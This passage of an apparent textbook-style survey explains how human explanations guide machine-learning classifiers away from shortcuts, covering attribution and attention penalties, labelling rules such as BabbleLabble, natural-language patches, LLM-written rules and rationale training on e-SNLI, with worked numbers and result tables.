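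Training with the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of attribution inside the boxes. Training with the mean absolute difference gave the best overlap with the boxes as a whole. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly changed the results with the Energy loss but made those with the absolute difference much worse. Boxes on 25 training photographs, 1% of one collection, could raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by 23 percentage points while lowering F1 by 0.3.

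The attribution method also mattered. Rao and colleagues tried Grad-CAM, input-times-gradient, and integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They also tried B-cos networks, whose design makes each pixel's contribution directly readable. A B-cos network guided at the pixel level placed 72% of its attribution inside the boxes and had an F1 of 79%, compared with 56% and 69% for a standard network.

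Calculating attributions at every training step takes a lot of computation. If the attributions are gradients, training needs gradients of gradients. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), on medical images, avoids this for some networks by treating part of the Grad-CAM calculation as constant. Rao and colleagues found that guiding a middle layer instead of the pixels made training 1.7 times as fast, with similar gains in the pixel-level scores.

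In general, though, there was a trade-off on the photographs between attribution inside the boxes and correct labels. The test photographs resembled the training ones, so the surroundings were still useful clues, which guidance discouraged the classifier from using. A separate experiment used Waterbirds-100, where the surroundings are not a reliable clue at test time. Every waterbird in the training images appears over water and every landbird over land, but the test images mix them. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

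The researchers then reversed the task, using the area outside each box as the rationale and asking for the background instead of the bird. Because bird and background always match in training, the labels were effectively unchanged. The correct answer for waterbirds over land was now "land", and accuracy on them still rose, from 56.6% to 62.8%. The two sets of rationales had moved the classifier in opposite directions, which is good evidence that they supplied information missing from the labels. The effect was modest, and even the guided bird classifier misclassified 44% of the waterbirds over land.

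Energy is a share, so it can reward relevant features without specifying how large their gradients should be. This answers one of Ross and colleagues' objections. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead rescales the network's gradients and a human importance map to comparable ranges, then compares them at several resolutions so that they need not match pixel for pixel. Using a share also prevents the network from satisfying the penalty merely by shrinking every gradient, as it could with the original penalty. For this reason, *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) divides the gradients on irrelevant parts by the total.

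### Supervising attention

For text, developers can apply an explanation loss to attention weights, which already assign a number to each word, or to each piece of a word the model splits up. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, call their version Supervised Rational Attention. It uses the weights with which BERT's special summary position, the one that feeds the final classification, draws on each word. The attention loss for one post is

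attention loss = (1/Σ_i m_i) × Σ_i m_i × (a_i / (Σ_j m_j a_j + ε) − r_i)²

Here a_i is the attention weight on word i, and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale highlighted that word and 0 otherwise. The value m_i is 1 for real words and 0 for the padding that makes posts the same length. The fraction turns the attention on real words into shares that add up to one, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The formula then averages the squared differences between these shares and r_i.

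Suppose a post has four words and annotators highlighted the first two. If the attention shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the loss is 0.485. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the loss is 0.125, the lowest possible value. It cannot reach zero because the shares add up to one while the highlights add up to two. The minimum always divides attention equally among the highlighted words, even if one of them matters far more than the rest. The earlier HateXplain models avoided the mismatch by averaging the annotators' highlights and converting them into shares too.

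The full objective for a post is

total loss = cross-entropy + α × attention loss

where α plays the role of λ and is 10 in the main experiments. The second term applies only to posts that have highlights and a label of "offensive" or "hate speech". Ordinary posts contribute only their labels, so the loss doesn't directly teach the model where to attend in a harmless post that mentions a religion.

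BERT has 144 sets of attention weights, called heads, and the main experiments supervised only one of them. The others could still carry information from unmarked words. Raising α from 0 to 100 greatly increased the agreement between the supervised head and the annotators, while the classifier's F1 stayed about the same.

The penalty can also use measures other than attention. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applies a squared distance to words' integrated gradients, which measure their influence on the output more directly than attention does.

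### When the two losses conflict

At each training step, the software adds the gradient of the label loss to the gradient of the weighted explanation loss. If "December" predicts the labels, raising its weight might lower the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and raise the weighted explanation loss at the same rate. The two gradients then cancel, and the weight does not change. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that such conflicts slow training or leave the classifier with a poor compromise between the two losses.

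The two losses do not always conflict. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs. Both losses fell together, and validation accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. This would be expected if some set of parameters satisfies both the labels and the rationales, as in the colour images. No such set exists for the pneumonia records, because the asthma rule fits their labels better.

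Tao and Shokri propose to take the two steps in turn, and to compare internal features instead of attribution scores. Their highlights must contain enough evidence to determine the label. They insert an extra linear "mapping layer" between the network's image-processing layers and its final classification layers. Each round of training then has these steps:

1. Classify the full image, calculate the cross-entropy and update the whole network.
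2. Make a second image that keeps only the highlighted region.
3. Run both images through the image-processing layers, and pass the result for the full image through the mapping layer as well.
4. Convert each set of internal features into positive shares that add up to one. Call the shares p for the highlighted region and q for the full image.
5. Calculate the difference Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and update only the mapping layer to reduce it.

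The mapping layer learns to turn the features of a full image into features close to those of its highlighted region. The last step does not update the image-processing layers, so it cannot undo what they have just learned from the labels.

One experiment used simple drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, and cats, with round heads. Both had rectangular bodies, and the highlights covered the tip of the triangle or part of the circle's edge. To check which rule the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri removed the bodies from the test drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. In a second experiment, networks learned to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, and Tao and Shokri then tested them on pentagons, which were vertical slices of the triangles. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks.

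| New test | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle or circle | 50 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| Triangle or circle | 100 | 0.623 | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| Triangle or circle | 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.916 |
| Pentagon direction | 10 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.710 |
| Pentagon direction | 50 | 0.713 | 0.596 | 0.833 |
| Pentagon direction | 100 | 0.673 | 0.605 | 0.855 |

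These tests are useful because they measure decisions on new images and don't depend on an attribution method. The gradient penalty helped little and often did worse than labels alone. On photographs of two similar bird species, with the beaks highlighted and only 60 training images, accuracy was 0.684 with labels alone, 0.749 with the gradient penalty and 0.860 with the new method. In one exception, labels alone did slightly better than the new method after training on 1,000 fox-and-cat drawings, 90% of them from one class, scoring 0.834 against 0.825 on triangles and circles.

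The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose its two learning rates from several combinations and gave the gradient penalty less tuning. (They followed Ross and colleagues in balancing the two terms, which led to a weight of 0.001 for the drawings, a million times smaller than the original 1,000. Such weights clearly don't transfer between implementations.)

The evidence also doesn't establish that conflicting gradients were the main problem. When Tao and Shokri kept the mapping layer but trained on both losses at once, final accuracy with 50 fox-and-cat drawings was 0.749, compared with 0.750 for alternating steps. With 50 triangles, joint training was slightly more accurate. With 30 bird photographs, alternating was much better, at 0.777 compared with 0.545 for joint training. The benefit therefore varies with the task, and some of it comes from comparing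 internal features.

Classifiers trained with the method still relied partly on shortcuts. When the researchers trained on 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, each with an added square whose position revealed the class, accuracy on clean drawings was 0.728, compared with 0.601 for training on labels alone. The same method had reached 0.903 when the training drawings had no squares. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that it cannot make a network rely only on the right reasons.

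### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

The gradient penalty is also weak because it measures the gradient only at the training examples. In Decoy MNIST, the grey squares have ten possible shades in training. A network could have a zero gradient at each shade and still change its answer between them, so the penalty would be zero even if the network relied completely on the shade.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient within a neighbourhood of each example:

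explanation loss = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖A ∘ ∇f(x + A ∘ ξ)‖

A again marks the irrelevant features, and ∘ means multiplication feature by feature. The vector ξ is a change to the input, and ε limits its size. Multiplying by A restricts the change to marked features. ∇f is the input gradient, and the double bars denote its overall size. If this size never exceeds δ in the neighbourhood, changing the marked features by a distance r within that neighbourhood changes the output by at most δ × r. The original penalty gives no such limit.

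Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for a complex network, so the team tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the worst. The second searches step by step for a bad change. The third, called "certified", calculates an upper limit on the effect of any allowed change.

They tested these on Decoy MNIST and on film reviews with an added name. The name was "spielberg" in every favourable training review and "jonah" in every unfavourable one, and was chosen at random in the test reviews. The table gives the average accuracy across groups of test examples, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets.

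| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Film reviews with decoy names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 63.9% (22.4%) | 50.0% (0.1%) |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2% (85.4%) | 71.4% (64.7%) |
| Random samples | 93.3% (88.9%) | 78.2% (74.0%) |
| Step-by-step search | 93.5% (89.5%) | 86.8% (83.0%) |
| Certified limit | 97.0% (94.7%) | not tested |

The neighbourhood penalty made a much larger difference on the film reviews, although the worst-group figures there varied considerably between runs. The certified version gave the best result on the digits, but its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. They also applied their methods to photographs of skin and plants, two well-known cases where classifiers learn real shortcuts.

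In their experiments with the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, accuracy barely depended on how many images had marks, but it fell quickly when they changed the strength of weight decay. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the improvement that many earlier studies credited to the explanations. Weight decay alone cannot explain the original result, because Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without marks. Still, a fair comparison requires tuning weight decay for the labels-only classifier as well.

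The most harmful error in the marks was marking too large an area as irrelevant, because the penalty then suppressed real evidence. Marking too small an area had little effect. Rao and colleagues similarly found that loose boxes around relevant objects do little harm under the Energy loss. In both cases, a reviewer who is unsure about a region should leave it unpenalised. Penalising only some of several shortcuts may make the classifier rely more on the others.

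A classifier can also remain vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in features that nobody marked. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) therefore combines an explanation loss with training on inputs altered in this way.

### Learning the masks instead of collecting them

Marking regions by hand takes time, and automatically produced marks can be poor. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented ALIGN, which trains a second network, the "masker", to produce the marks. The classifier is first trained normally, and then training alternates between the two networks. The masker is trained to select a small, smooth region such that the classifier gives the correct class a high probability from that region alone and a low probability from the rest. The classifier then trains on the labels and on an explanation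 loss that compares its Grad-CAM map with the masker's region.

They trained each classifier on one of four photograph collections and tested it on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than training on labels alone in eight of the 12 combinations. Some gains and some losses were large. When tested on Caltech101, ALIGN raised accuracy from 90.0% to 96.6% after training on LabelMe but lowered it from 73.4% to 65.8% after training on SUN09.

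Another comparison used masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines objects regardless of the classification task. On six of eight datasets, training with these masks gave lower accuracy than training without the explanation loss, which supports the team's argument that poor masks can be worse than none.

ALIGN's masker, however, learns which regions matter from the classifier's own predictions and the training labels, not from a reviewer. If a grey square in the corner reveals the digit, a mask that keeps the square will score well, and the explanation loss will then train the classifier to rely on it.

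## Turning written explanations into rules that label data or correct a model

An explanation loss needs marks on particular parts of an input, and a reviewer's sentence often doesn't supply them. Software can instead translate the sentence into a labelling function, a small rule that labels some examples and abstains on the rest. The rule can then label examples the reviewer never saw. Hancock and colleagues built BabbleLabble, the best-known system of this kind, to reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. Later researchers adapted the idea to correct classifiers that had already learned something wrong.

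### From one sentence to a set of candidate rules

One of BabbleLabble's tasks was to decide whether a sentence from a news article suggests that two named people are married. One sentence described how Joan Ridsdale faced a large tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". For this pair, the annotator wrote, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." Person 2 is the second person named in the sentence, here Gordon.

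A parser turns this explanation into code. It uses a grammar of 200 templates, which the team wrote after collecting 500 explanations from crowd workers to learn how people phrase them. Some templates replace words with symbols, so that "within three words of" becomes a test of distance. Others combine symbols into larger expressions until one expression covers the whole explanation. The parser can skip words that it doesn't recognise. Here it is meant to produce a rule that assigns the label "married" if "her husband" occurs within three words of the second name, and otherwise assigns no label.

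The parser returns every reading that the grammar allows, including wrong ones. Thirty explanations for the marriage task produced 156 candidate rules, and only 10% of them matched a translation done by hand. BabbleLabble then applies two kinds of filter that need no additional labels.

The semantic filter runs each candidate rule on the sentence the annotator was explaining and discards the rule if it does not give the annotator's label. For example, one annotator wrote that "his wife" appears "right before" the second name. The parser can take "right" to mean "immediately" or "to the right". In that sentence "his wife" is to the left of the name, so the filter discards the second reading.

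The pragmatic filters use the labels that each candidate rule assigns across the whole unlabelled collection. They remove rules that give every example the same label, and rules whose labels match or nearly match those of another rule. If several readings of one explanation remain, BabbleLabble keeps the one that labels the fewest examples.

On the marriage task, the semantic filter removed 19 candidates and the pragmatic filters removed 118, leaving another 19, of which 84% were correct translations. The filters affected the final classifier much more than the quality of the parser did. Without the filters, the classifier's average F1 over three tasks fell from 46.6 to 31.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Replacing the parser's output with perfect translations raised it only to 46.8.

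### Estimating each rule's accuracy without labels

BabbleLabble ran the surviving rules on 22,195 unlabelled pairs of names. Rules often disagree, and some are much more accurate than others, so a majority vote can be wrong. A label model estimates each rule's accuracy using only the pattern of votes, without knowing the true labels. It gives each rule two weights, one for how often it votes and one for how often it is right. Training looks for the weights that make the observed votes most probable, taking every possible set of true labels into account.

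A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that three rules vote on every sentence and are right more often than not. Suppose also that each is equally accurate on married and unmarried pairs, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The accuracy of rules can be worked out from how often they agree, without checking any labels. If rules A and B agree on 74% of the sentences, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies that fit are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

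Now suppose that A votes "married" and the other two vote "not married". A's vote gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of "married", and the other two together give odds of (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or about 9.3, against. The label model gives "married" a probability of 0.49, whereas a majority vote would choose "not married" outright. The final classifier trains on these probabilities.

The estimate goes wrong when rules make the same mistakes. Two rules that both look for "husband" will agree on the same wrong sentences, which makes both seem accurate. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this with larger sets of rules. On a dataset of user requests, the labels improved up to 20 rules of each of three types but were worse with 40 of each. The researchers suggest that correlated or poor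 rules produced a false consensus.

They also compared a majority vote with the label model from Snorkel, the software that BabbleLabble used. The two performed about equally well on film reviews and user requests, but Snorkel's model did better on financial comments, with a label-quality score of 0.638 compared with 0.595.

### What 30 explanations achieved in 2018

BabbleLabble trained a logistic regression classifier whose features were words and grammatical links around and between the two names. It could pick up clues that no annotator had mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, for example, it gave a large weight to the phrase "could produce a". Its average F1 was 4.3 points higher than that of the rules and label model applied directly to the test sentences.

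The table compares classifiers trained with explanations and with ordinary labels. The protein task was to decide whether one protein acts on another.

| Training input | Marriage | Disease | Protein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 30 labels | 15.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | not tested |
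| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | not tested | not tested |

Collecting 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 labels. On the marriage task, matching the explanations took more than 3,000 labels. The advantage was much smaller on the protein task, where 300 labels did better than the explanations. These counts exclude the separate labelled set that the team used to choose training settings for every method, which had 2,796 examples for the marriage task. Logistic regression also starts with no knowledge of language, so it could learn very little from 30 labels. A classifier built on a pretrained language model would be harder to beat.

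In an earlier method, from 2017, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell gave translated explanations to a classifier as extra input features, and trained the parser and the classifier together. A classifier still needs labels to learn how much each feature should count. Hancock and colleagues tried their own rules both ways, and using them to label data gave an average F1 9.5 points higher over the three tasks than using them as features. On the marriage task, labelling scored 50.1 and features scored 33.9. More unlabelled text kept improving the classifiers trained on rule-made labels, but could not help those that used the rules as features. With perfect translations, the average gap shrank to 4.5 points, and features were slightly ahead on the disease task.

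### Rules that are themselves surface cues

BabbleLabble's rule about "her husband" would also label Joan and Gordon as married in the sentence "Joan thanked Anna and her husband Gordon". Other explanations relied on even weaker cues. One annotator labeled two people as not married if the sentence named more than two people and had "actor" or "actress" to the left of one of the pair's names. Another treated a pair of commas between two protein names as evidence that neither protein acts on the other.

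Cues like these can be shortcuts, and a classifier trained on labels from these rules can learn them. BabbleLabble's results are good evidence that explanations can reduce the number of labels needed. Those tests could not show whether explanations also remove shortcuts, because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, as with the film reviews of 2007.

A correctly translated explanation can still make a poor rule, because it may be true of one sentence but not of others. One annotator labelled two people as married because the word "husband" came right before the first person's name. The parser translated this correctly, but the rule was right only 13.6% of the time. Changing "first" to "second" raised its accuracy to 66.2%.

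Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, give a plainer example. An automatically generated rule labelled every product review containing "star" or "stars" as positive, including those that began "one star". Their system, RuleCleaner, repairs rules with a small set of labelled examples in two steps:

1. It calculates the fewest changes to the rules' votes that would give every labelled example enough votes, most of them correct, and bring every rule up to a minimum accuracy.
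2. It adds conditions to individual rules until they produce those votes.

The repaired rule votes "negative" if a review contains both "star" and "one". This is an improvement, but the rule still only matches words, so it would vote "negative" on "five stars, one of my best purchases" unless a labelled example like that one led to another repair.

### Explaining why a pattern is misleading

To remove a shortcut, a reviewer has to describe what the classifier is doing wrong. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents REMOTE, a method that gathers these descriptions for classifiers trained on one collection of text and about to be used on another. An annotator sees a sentence from the new collection, the classifier's prediction, and the attribution score for each word. If the scores look wrong, the annotator labels the sentence, describes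 the pattern, and states which scores should rise or fall.

In one case, a classifier labeled "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gave "distressing" a low score. The annotator described a negative word followed immediately by "than" and then a positive word, gave the label "negative", and asked for a higher score on "distressing". A parser converted this into a rule, and REMOTE searched for other sentences with the same problem.

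Exact matching would find very few, so REMOTE allows near matches. It compares BERT's internal representations of words, which lets "more depressing than entertaining" match the example. Conditions about distance can hold partly. If an annotator specifies "within three words" and two words are five apart, the condition scores

1 − ¼ × ((5 − 3) / (3 + 1))² ≈ 0.94

To combine two conditions joined by "and", REMOTE adds their scores and subtracts 1, so scores of 0.94 and 0.80 combine to 0.74. A sentence counts as a match if its final score passes a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.55 and 0.7.

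Training then minimises

label loss + α × (attribution loss + interaction loss)

The attribution loss is the squared difference between a phrase's score and its target, which is 1 if the annotator wanted the score to rise and 0 if they wanted it to fall. The interaction loss does the same for pairs of phrases, where the score is how much the importance of one phrase changes when the software masks the other. This lets an annotator object to a combination of phrases without objecting to either one alone.

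The main test was on hate speech. Three graduate students wrote explanations for posts from Gab, a social network. They spent 80 minutes reading 212 posts and writing 34 explanations for classifiers first trained on the HatEval dataset. Those explanations matched 370 unlabelled posts. For classifiers first trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist website, they wrote 40 explanations in 94 minutes.

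The researchers measured F1 on Gab posts and bias on 77,000 artificial sentences. For each identity term, such as the name of a religious group, they calculated how far the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged as hateful) differed from the overall rate. The bias score is the sum of these differences, so lower is better. Each table cell gives F1 first and bias second.

| Classifier and first dataset | Before | Score corrections only | Corrections and rule-made labels | Ordinary labels, same annotation time |
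| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Large, HatEval | 31.4 / 124.3 | 37.5 / 55.5 | 46.1 / 15.3 | 40.7 / 175.1 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront | 41.9 / 17.1 | 45.7 / 0.5 | 52.2 / 10.0 | 45.0 / 24.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval | 30.9 / 61.6 | 40.5 / 15.9 | 44.7 / 97.8 | 40.8 / 185.2 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront | 39.6 / 43.8 | 40.9 / 36.7 | 50.1 / 77.5 | 40.3 / 20.7 |

Correcting the scores reduced bias in all four cases and raised F1 slightly or moderately. Adding labels made by the rules raised F1 much further, but in three of the four cases it also increased bias compared with score corrections alone. Both RoBERTa classifiers ended up more biased than they started. This may be because every matched post was labeled "hateful" and hateful posts often name a group, so the added labels strengthened the shortcut that the score corrections had reduced.

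The bias score has a weakness, because a classifier that flagged none of the artificial sentences would get a perfect score of zero. Despite the improvement, the F1 of one classifier, the Stormfront BERT model, fell from 59.5 to 49.0 on its original data when the researchers used both corrections and labels. The evidence for the interaction loss is weaker than for the method as a whole. On a smaller BERT model, adding it to the attribution loss raised F1 from 36.8 to 39.9, but results varied by more than that between runs, and bias rose from 39.8 to 56.2.

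### Patches that state a condition and a consequence

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) show how a developer can correct a classifier without retraining it for each correction. The developer writes a patch, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", and the system applies it to new inputs straight away.

The system adds two components to a classifier built on T5, a language model from Google. A gate estimates the probability g that the patch's condition is true of the input. An interpreter predicts the label from the input together with the patch's consequence. The final prediction mixes the two:

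patched output = g × interpreter's output + (1 − g) × original output

Suppose the original classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.30 probability of being positive. If g is 0.95 and the interpreter's output is 0.90, the patched probability is 0.87. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", g might be 0.02. If the original output is 0.10 and the interpreter's output is again 0.90, the patched probability is only about 0.12. If there are several patches, the system uses the one with the highest g. Some patches state the label directly ("then label is negative") and need no interpreter.

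The researchers trained both components in advance on artificial sentences paired with patches. During this training, a component could have learned from the labels that "greasy" is bad and never used the patch. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers replaced such words with invented ones like "wug", whose meaning changed from example to example, so a component needed the patch to determine whether "wug" was good. They also made sure that the label could not be predicted from the patch alone.

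They compared written patches with the usual quick fix, patches that match exact words. The first four rows of the table are percentages and the last is F1.

| Test | Original classifier | Word-matching patches | Written patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that contain "star" | 93.1 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| The same words in their ordinary sense | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
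| Reviews where food and service differ | 52.1 | 55.1 | 79.6 |
| Marriage, on a new dataset | 65.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 |

In the fourth test, the patches told the classifier to judge a review by its food alone or its service alone, and the figures measure how often it did so. The gains on the first two tests are small. The third test has only 67 examples but is the most informative about shortcuts. A rule that replaces "bomb" with "good" makes mistakes on sentences about real bombs, but the written patch did not.

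Training on ordinary labels had a similar problem. Sixteen labelled examples were enough to match the patches on slang, but as the researchers added more examples, the classifier became significantly less accurate on ordinary uses of the same words, apparently because it had begun to treat them as signs of a particular sentiment regardless of context. Matching the patches on the "star" reviews and the marriage data took more than 100 labelled examples.

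The marriage test was out-of-domain, because the classifier was trained on BabbleLabble's data and tested on sentences from a different dataset. The developers looked at 20 errors and wrote seven patches, mostly to stop the classifier confusing "has a child with" and "is the child of". Six of the seven lowered the classifier's F1 when used alone, because the gate used them on sentences where they did not apply. They worked as a set because the gate usually ranked them correctly. Even so, the chosen patch actually applied in only 42.9% of the predictions that the set changed, and in 72.3% of the changes that corrected an error. The remaining corrections came from patches that did not apply to the sentence.

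A patch also leaves the original classifier unchanged. Where the gate's probability is close to zero, the output is nearly the same as the original and still reflects any shortcut the classifier used. The system can apply only one patch to an input, and the researchers expect it to do poorly on kinds of patches missing from its artificial training examples.

### Language models in place of hand-written parsers

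Most of BabbleLabble's failed translations came from phrasings that its grammar didn't cover, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" for "X comes before Y". Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to Annotate* that rules taken from explanations also miss many examples they should cover, because people can express the same thing in many ways.

Early language models were a poor replacement for the grammar. Papanikolaou (2021), in *Teach me how to Label*, trained T5 to turn descriptions into Python labelling functions, using 193 examples collected from public code. The best version reproduced the reference code exactly about 5% of the time. That figure understates the model's ability, since different code can do the same thing, but a reviewer could not have relied on the model.

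Newer systems use general-purpose language models to write and revise rules. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user or a language model fills in lists of words and phrases for each label, so nobody has to write code. The software selects texts on which the rules disagree or the classifier is uncertain, and the language model suggests corrections to the labels and the rules. Users labelled text at least as accurately with DALL as with three existing approaches, and in much less time.

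*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model only while building the rules. The model receives labelled examples, corrections and written feedback, which in a fraud system could be an analyst's note on a wrongly blocked payment. It then writes rules, checks their errors and proposes changes. The software accepts a change only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall, or if precision rises. The finished rules make the decisions, so there is no further classifier to train.

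Their main test was finding personal information in court decisions. Some of it, such as dates and case numbers, has a recognisable format, but identifying people and organisations depends on meaning.

| How the language model wrote the rules | F1, recognisable format | F1, depends on meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| With repeated revisions | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Keeping only revisions that passed the check | 83.5 | 44.4 |

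As with BabbleLabble's filters, checking the rules was at least as important as writing them. But the check can miss a bad rule if the held-back examples don't include cases it gets wrong. A rule for quantities matched two passages in the held-back text and was right both times. In the test text it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and its F1 was 5.7 before the researchers repaired it with written feedback. RuleChef reduces this risk by ranking rules by a cautious estimate of their precision. At the usual 95% confidence level, that estimate is about 0.34 for a rule that was right two times out of two and 0.89 for one that was right 95 times out of 100.

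Language models also tend to write rules that make shortcuts likely. Lam and colleagues describe one system whose language model labelled restaurant reviews using lists of phrases such as "highly recommend" and "rude staff". None of its rules covered a complaint that a restaurant had closed to the public while its sign still gave opening hours. Their system, EXPONA, adds small classifiers trained on a few hundred labelled examples, but the benefit over using those labels alone was often modest. On film reviews, the final classifier's F1 was 0.738, compared with 0.724 for a network trained only on the 375 labelled reviews. On medical abstracts, both scored 0.806.

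EXPONA's language model writes its word rules from a description of the task and the names of the labels, so the rules contain no reviewer's reasons. The model may have learned that "terrible" is a bad sign in a review, but it has no information about why a particular hospital's asthma patients survived unless someone at the hospital explains it. A reviewer's explanation can supply that information, either as a rule or as text given to a language model. Murty and colleagues tried the second approach in 2022 by placing the patch in front of the input. In one of their controlled tests, T5's prediction changed for 36% of the inputs to which the patch did not apply.

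## Training language models to read and write reasons

A language model can learn from a reviewer's sentence without a parser, because it already takes in and produces ordinary text. It writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and calculates the probability of each from all the text before it. A developer can use it as a classifier by training it to write the label, and can also train it to write the reviewer's reason. The label can depend on the reason the model writes only if the model writes that reason first.

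### Four arrangements

The moderator in the earlier example removed the comment "Muslims like you should not be allowed to vote here" and wrote, "It would take the vote from people because of their religion." Developers commonly use an explanation like this in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the model does | How the reason can affect the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason, then label | Reads the comment, writes the reason, then writes the label | During training, and directly in use |
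| Label, then reason | Reads the comment, writes the label, then writes the reason | During training only |
| Separate tasks | Learns to predict the label and to write the reason as two tasks with mostly shared parameters | During training only; the developer can drop the reason in use |
| Explained examples in the prompt | Reads a few comments with their reasons and labels, then a new comment | Directly, but only while the examples are in the prompt, because the parameters do not change |

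With x for the comment, r for the reason and y for the label, the first two arrangements split the same probability in different ways:

reason first: p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

label first: p(y | x) × p(r | x, y)

In the label-first version, the model predicts the label from p(y | x), which does not include the reason, so the reason cannot change the decision. In the reason-first version, the model uses p(y | x, r), so the reason can change the decision, but the model may still work out the label from the comment and ignore the reason. A stricter design withholds the comment and predicts the label from the reason alone, p(y | r). According to Hartmann and Sonntag, researchers introduced this design to make models easier to interpret, not more accurate.

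Reasons can help during training even if the model doesn't use them directly to predict the label. To write "because of their religion", a model needs internal features that represent whom the comment is about and what the comment calls for. It can use the same features to predict the label, although it doesn't have to.

The length of reasons is a practical difficulty because the training loss adds up the cross-entropy of every word. If the model gives each of a reason's 12 words a probability of 0.25 and the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reason contributes 16.6 to the loss and the label only 0.7. The model then learns mostly how to word the reason, unless the developer gives the label extra weight.

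### Human-written reasons for sentence pairs

Much of this research relies on *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added human explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled "entailment" if the first sentence implies the second, "contradiction" if it rules the second out, and "neutral" if it does neither. One pair is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." A worker explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

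SNLI has well-known shortcuts. For instance, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in second sentences labelled as contradictions. A model given only the second sentence can get 67% of the labels right, about twice the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

To collect the explanations, the researchers asked 6,325 crowd workers to highlight the essential words and write a sentence using at least half of them. Software blocked very short answers and copies of the input. The researchers also replaced the 11% of explanations that only filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". They estimated the remaining error rate at about 10% overall and 20% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several points needed.

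Camburu and colleagues then tested whether a shortcut that predicts labels can also produce reasons. They trained one model to write explanations using only the second sentence of each pair, and a similar model to predict labels from the same sentence. On the same 100 test pairs, the first model got about 7 explanations right and the second got 66 labels right. This is a good argument for training on written reasons, since a model has to learn more about the input to write them than to guess the label.

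However, the extra learning did not improve the labels. The table compares three models, with the explanations graded by hand on the first 100 test pairs.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 84.0% | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation, then label from the explanation alone | 81.7% | 64% |

The label-first percentage covers only the pairs that the model labelled correctly, and the model gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about two thirds of those. The researchers had selected this model for its label accuracy, which probably made its explanations worse. On two other collections of sentence pairs, it was at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the labels-only model. On one of them, MultiNLI, only 2% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right.

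The strict reason-first design produced better explanations, but it too could reach a correct label from a bad one. Given a sentence about a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and another about a man eating a sandwich, it wrote, "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously." That is false, but it led to the correct label, "contradiction". The wording of an explanation often reveals the label whether or not the explanation is true. A network that read only the human explanations predicted the label correctly 97% of the time.

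### Planting a false cue

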